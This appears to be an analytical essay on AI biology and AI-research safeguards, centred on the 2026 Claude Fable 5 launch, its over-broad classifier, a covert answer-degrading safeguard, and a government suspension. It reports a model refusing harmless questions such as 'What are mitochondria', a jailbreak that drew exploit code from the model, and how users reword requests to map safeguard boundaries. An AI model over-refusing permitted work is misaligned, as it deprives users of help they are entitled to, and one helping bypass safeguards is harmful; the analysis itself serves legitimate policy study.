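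Surveys that divide respondents by how much they use AI, such as Annenberg Public Policy Center's (2026) survey of 1,320 adults, give a somewhat better picture of the views of people affected by restrictions. But a biology block may affect an occasional user in a virology laboratory much more often than a heavy user who drafts emails all day.

Futurism mentions a report by the academic publisher Wiley which found that scientists trust AI less than they did in 2024. A scientist who distrusts AI might welcome tighter safeguards, or might not care about losing help that seemed unreliable anyway. Neither the opinion of scientists in general nor the complaints on OpenAI's forum can replace a survey of biologists.

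### A survey question with the price in it

To measure acceptance of a biology restriction, a survey would have to state what the company blocks, how much danger the block removes, how often it stops harmless questions and who loses by it. Few people can weigh all this without some preparation. Program for Public Consultation (2025) offers a useful model, because its questionnaire on AI gives people background before asking for their opinion. After a similar briefing, one question might read:

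"Some AI companies block certain biology questions because the answers could help someone start an epidemic. Suppose the chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is 30 in 10,000 each year, and these blocks lower it to 20 in 10,000. Suppose the blocks also stop one in 20 of your harmless questions about health and biology, and each mistake takes up half an hour of your time. Should the company keep the blocks, loosen them and accept a somewhat higher risk, or remove them?"

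Respondents should also be able to answer "not sure." The starting risk matches the median forecast of 0.3% a year. The other figures are invented, and the assumed fall of a third favors the developer.

The researchers should randomly assign half the respondents to read "that you ask" and the other half to read "that scientists ask". If 70% would keep the blocks when scientists are affected and 50% when respondents themselves are affected, the 20-point difference would measure how much of the support depends on the blocks affecting somebody else.

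The second detail is the size of the benefit. Half of each group would be told that the blocks lower the risk only to 29 in 10,000, a tenth of the reduction in the other version. The larger reduction would save at least 100 lives a year on average, and the smaller one at least ten. If support were the same for both, people would be responding to the word "epidemic" rather than the numbers, much like the people who offered the same insurance premium for very different risks. A developer could not then cite their answers as evidence that people thought this trade was worth making.

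About 800 people, 200 for each of the four versions, would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points for either detail. The survey would need a separate sample of working biologists, because a national sample of that size would include only one or two. The researchers should draw this sample at random from a list such as the staff of university departments, rather than recruit through a forum about blocked questions. They should also ask both groups whether the company, a regulator or a panel that includes biologists should set the error rate.

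Biologists who have never had a request blocked would still be guessing how they would feel. A developer could find out by asking users the same question the day after its classifier blocked one of their requests, using its own model's actual figures instead of the invented ones.

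## The Claude Fable 5 restrictions of 2026

Claude Fable 5 would have suited such a survey, because Anthropic restricted one subject openly and another secretly, then revised both restrictions within two months. Anthropic released the model on Tuesday 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same system with some safeguards off. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went at first to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

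### The restriction Anthropic announced

Anthropic explained the biology restriction in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Its earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and the company was no longer certain this was enough. It was concerned about well-resourced attackers, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Anthropic had not trained them for this task, yet they outperformed specialised protein models. Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

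For the time being, Fable 5 would redirect most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model, and notify the user each time. The same applied to cybersecurity requests and to suspected distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic wrote that it had prioritized a quick and safe release, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

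The restrictions were broad. According to the news site Silicon Canals, reporters at The Verge and Business Insider found that Fable 5 did not answer the question "What are mitochondria" or questions about mRNA vaccines and prions. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, triggered the classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by typing only "Hello". Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

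Anthropic's main reassurance was that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. A biologist can learn very little from that average. If 3% of sessions were about biology (an invented figure), the company could have redirected all of them and still reported the same thing. Independent tests suggest that it came close to doing so. Vals AI, a company that tests models, found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. Artificial Analysis, another tester, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, most of them science questions.

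Falling back to Opus 4.8 often made little difference to the user, though. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI found that the two models together scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 declined, but the score fell to 56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered more than a third of the test, and someone asking about mitochondria would hardly have noticed a drop in quality. The fallback probably lowered quality more on longer work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of those same tasks.

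Users also saw different things depending on how they reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, a notice named the model that had answered. According to the system card, developers who connected their own software got a refusal with a stated reason and had to switch on the fallback themselves. Claude Code recorded the change of model in a separate log entry, so testers could miss the change unless they searched the logs, even though the restriction had been openly announced.

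The classifiers also made it hard for outsiders to check the danger that justified them. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on biology got answers mostly from Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5 was not publicly available. Anthropic had also begun keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days to help it detect attacks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to do its verified evaluation because that would have meant handing over its private questions.

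### The restriction it hid

A second safeguard targeted people who build frontier AI models. Anthropic left it out of the launch post but described it in the 319-page system card. Willison's blog post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) reproduces the original passage. If someone asked for help with, for example, the software for training a large model across many chips, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful through safeguards that would "not be visible to the user". It might alter the prompt, shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or use a lightly retrained version.

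Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 might speed up other developers, who could then build equally risky systems without equal protections. It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, so critics could easily see the safeguard as a way to protect its business.

The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been much larger than the first figure suggests. If they sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for nearly all the affected requests, Anthropic would have weakened about 30% of the answers they received. They may well have been heavier users than most, which would lower the share, but that share is also an average and of little use to the people affected.

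Some press reports confused the two restrictions. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described Fable 5 as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model, which combines the secrecy of one safeguard with the method of the other. Silicon Canals distinguished the two but misquoted the launch post, implying that the announced classifiers triggered in more than 95% of sessions. The real figure was below 5%. A reader of both articles could have concluded that Anthropic was secretly switching nearly all users to a weaker model.

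The hidden safeguard caused an uproar within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes prominent critics, some of whom objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote of "secret sabotage" and thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

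Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected instead that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would worsen the imbalance of power. Showing users a notice would not resolve that objection. Willison also wanted the company to drop the whole category of restriction.

### The apology and the trade-off

Anthropic gave way almost at once, announcing on the evening of 10 June that it would make the safeguard visible and apologising for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction itself, but flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as biology requests already did.

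A second post by Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, gives a fuller explanation. Anthropic argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Someone who sees a notice after each blocked request can reword the request until the notice stops appearing, and so learn where the boundary is. The classifier then has to catch the rewordings too, which means also catching harmless questions that resemble them. A hidden safeguard gives people less to probe, so the developer can block a narrower range of requests. Anthropic had expected very few false positives from the hidden version and warned that there might be more while it refined the visible one.

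This advantage is real, and it would apply to biology too. A hidden safeguard that wrongly weakened one answer in 10,000 would make fewer errors than an open one that wrongly blocked one in 20. But users can't work around or report a mistake they don't know about, so Anthropic would have had to find a hidden safeguard's errors by itself.

Secrecy also creates doubt among people the safeguard never affects. Anyone working on AI training who got a poor answer from Fable 5 in its first days had to wonder whether it was an ordinary mistake. The policy was what Pozen calls a shallow secret, because Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card and people knew that some answers were being weakened. They couldn't tell which ones, so each use of the policy was what he calls a deep secret.

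The hidden version would probably have been least effective against the companies Anthropic was most worried about. A firm that trains large models measures how well its code runs and can compare Fable 5's suggestions with another model's, so it would probably notice a drop in quality sooner than a student would.

### Nineteen days offline

There was hardly any time to see whether the visible version worked. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict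 access to the most advanced AI models.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the letter, so most of what the public knows about its grounds comes from Anthropic. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak.

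As far as anyone outside the government knows, the order was therefore about cybersecurity, not the biology restriction. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the demonstration code.

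Anthropic's objections closely resembled those of its own blocked users. It complained that it had not received the details, argued that other models gave the same help, and asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A biologist whose question about saponin went unanswered could make much the same complaints to Anthropic. The government's action was far more drastic, since it removed a whole product by legal order, while Anthropic downgrades some answers and its customers can leave. Even so, the company evidently found it hard to accept a restriction without seeing the evidence for it.

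The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Researchers from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The company could therefore explain the extra blocks as necessary to get the model back, but hardly as a large gain in safety.

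### How Anthropic narrowed the biology block

Anthropic used the redeployment to explain how it sets its classifiers, and gave a similar account for biology on 7 August. Requests range from clearly benign through dual-use to clearly harmful, and Anthropic wants to block both dual-use and harmful ones. Because classifiers make mistakes, it sets the boundary within the benign range, which means some requests that are very likely harmless are also blocked. These requests make up the safety margin.

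The margin gives the classifier room for error, since a harmful request that looks slightly more innocent than it is will still be blocked. It also weakens jailbreaks, because someone who finds a minor trick may get past the boundary but only into the margin, where the answers are of little use to an attacker. Anthropic made the cybersecurity margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. At launch, the classifier also blocked almost all of biology.

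To narrow the classifier, Anthropic rewrote its "constitution", the rules for what to block and allow. This is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. The company described harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside Anthropic to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

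In Anthropic's tests, fallbacks to another model on biology requests fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms and teach biology with far fewer interruptions, and give clinicians more help. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Requests in those fields now went to Claude Opus 5 instead of the older Opus 4.8.

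If people asked the same mix of questions before and after the change, the 85% figure means that most fallbacks under the old classifier were for questions Anthropic let Fable 5 answer two months later. But virologists can learn little from either this figure or the 95% figure about how often their own questions trigger fallbacks. Suppose that 990 of every 1,000 fallbacks under the old classifier involved patients and students, and ten involved virologists. Cutting the first group's fallbacks by 86% would reduce the total by 85%, even if all ten fallbacks involving virologists remained.

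The company's later wording suggests that something like this happened. In August it applied the 85% figure to biology-related fallbacks in general. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the same figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, and added that life-science research would still go to an Opus model. If research fallbacks hardly changed, both claims can be right only if elementary and medical questions had accounted for nearly all the fallbacks.

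Anthropic's August post doesn't give the share of dangerous requests that the new classifier misses. A company can reduce fallbacks by training a classifier to sort requests better, or by moving the boundary and accepting more risk. Anthropic says it moved the boundary and improved the classifier. Without a miss rate, readers can't tell how much of the drop in fallbacks came from each change.

Anthropic defended the broad block at launch by arguing that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. This is a good argument, because biologists would have been using Opus 4.8 during the delay anyway and so lost little from the early release, while everyone else got about 40 days with Fable 5 before the August update, not counting the time offline. But it only justifies a block that lasts until the classifier improves, and professional biologists were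 still waiting after it had improved.

### The same block on better models

They were still waiting in November. Fable 5.1, released in September, kept the August biology safeguards. Anthropic relaxed the model's cybersecurity rules further, letting it look for software vulnerabilities but not develop ways to exploit them. The company expected Claude Code users to see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Fable 5.2 still sent flagged biology requests to Opus 5, and Anthropic directed researchers to its verification programme.

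Meanwhile, the gap between Fable and its fallback had grown. In Anthropic's September figures, Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Opus 5 scored 29.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. That difference could be chance. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 on the same test. The test covers science in general, and Fable's scores include any biology tasks that an Opus model completed, so the gap in biology alone could be quite different. But under the same rule, a scientist whose request went to Opus 5 may have lost almost nothing in August and a great deal in November.

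By then Anthropic had a stronger Opus model, Opus 5.5, but the company may have avoided using it as the biology fallback because the model is too capable. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on a protein design test, close to Mythos 5.2's 85.1%. Opus 5 answered the saponin question, but Opus 5.5 declined it. Oddly, then, if Fable 5.2 flagged that question, its user might well get an answer from Opus 5 that an Opus 5.5 user couldn't get.

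Public evidence of the threat also came late. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed misuse in September that could have supported biological weapons. By then, biologists had been under the Fable 5 restriction for most of the summer, and Anthropic had publicly justified it mainly with test results and general warnings.

### Anger without a comparison group

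Both restrictions made people angry, but Anthropic apologised only for hiding one of them. It acknowledged that the biology block was frustrating and promised to improve it. The company evidently thought the secrecy was wrong but the excessive blocking was justified for a time.

The episode can't establish that users will accept an open restriction but not a hidden one, because the two restrictions differed in much more than visibility. The hidden one affected AI researchers, many of whom are prominent on social media, and it may have helped Anthropic against competitors. It also deliberately made answers worse, whereas the open one, the biology block, passed the question to a weaker model that tried to answer it properly. People might have objected just as strongly if Anthropic had openly weakened answers.

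The switch from hidden to visible could have been a better test, since the subject and the affected users stayed the same. But Anthropic promised the change for the same week the government order took the model offline, which left almost no time to observe how users responded.

Angry posts are also a poor measure of trust. Goldman quotes a handful of well-known people, while Anthropic claimed to have deployed the model to hundreds of millions. Some prominent users were not angry. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, praised the model's performance and didn't focus on the restrictions.

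Usage and subscription figures would be better evidence, but Anthropic's posts about Fable 5 don't include any that separate biologists from other customers. Overall totals would be hard to interpret, because a fall in use over the summer could have resulted from any of several changes in access and price. Subscribers first got Fable 5 at no extra cost, then lost it for 19 days. When it returned, many could use up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits. Verasight's June poll on trust in Anthropic doesn't settle the matter either, because a single poll can't show whether the episode changed anyone's mind.

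The August update is more promising, because it lifted the block for some biology users and left it in place for others on the same day. Suppose 40% of people with blocked medical questions and 40% of virologists had been returning to Fable 5 each week, and after the update the first figure rose to 50% while the second didn't change. If nothing else affected the two groups differently, the ten-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much the block had discouraged people from using the model. Anthropic would have needed to count these users at the time, because it deletes nearly all of its business customers' Fable conversations after 30 days.
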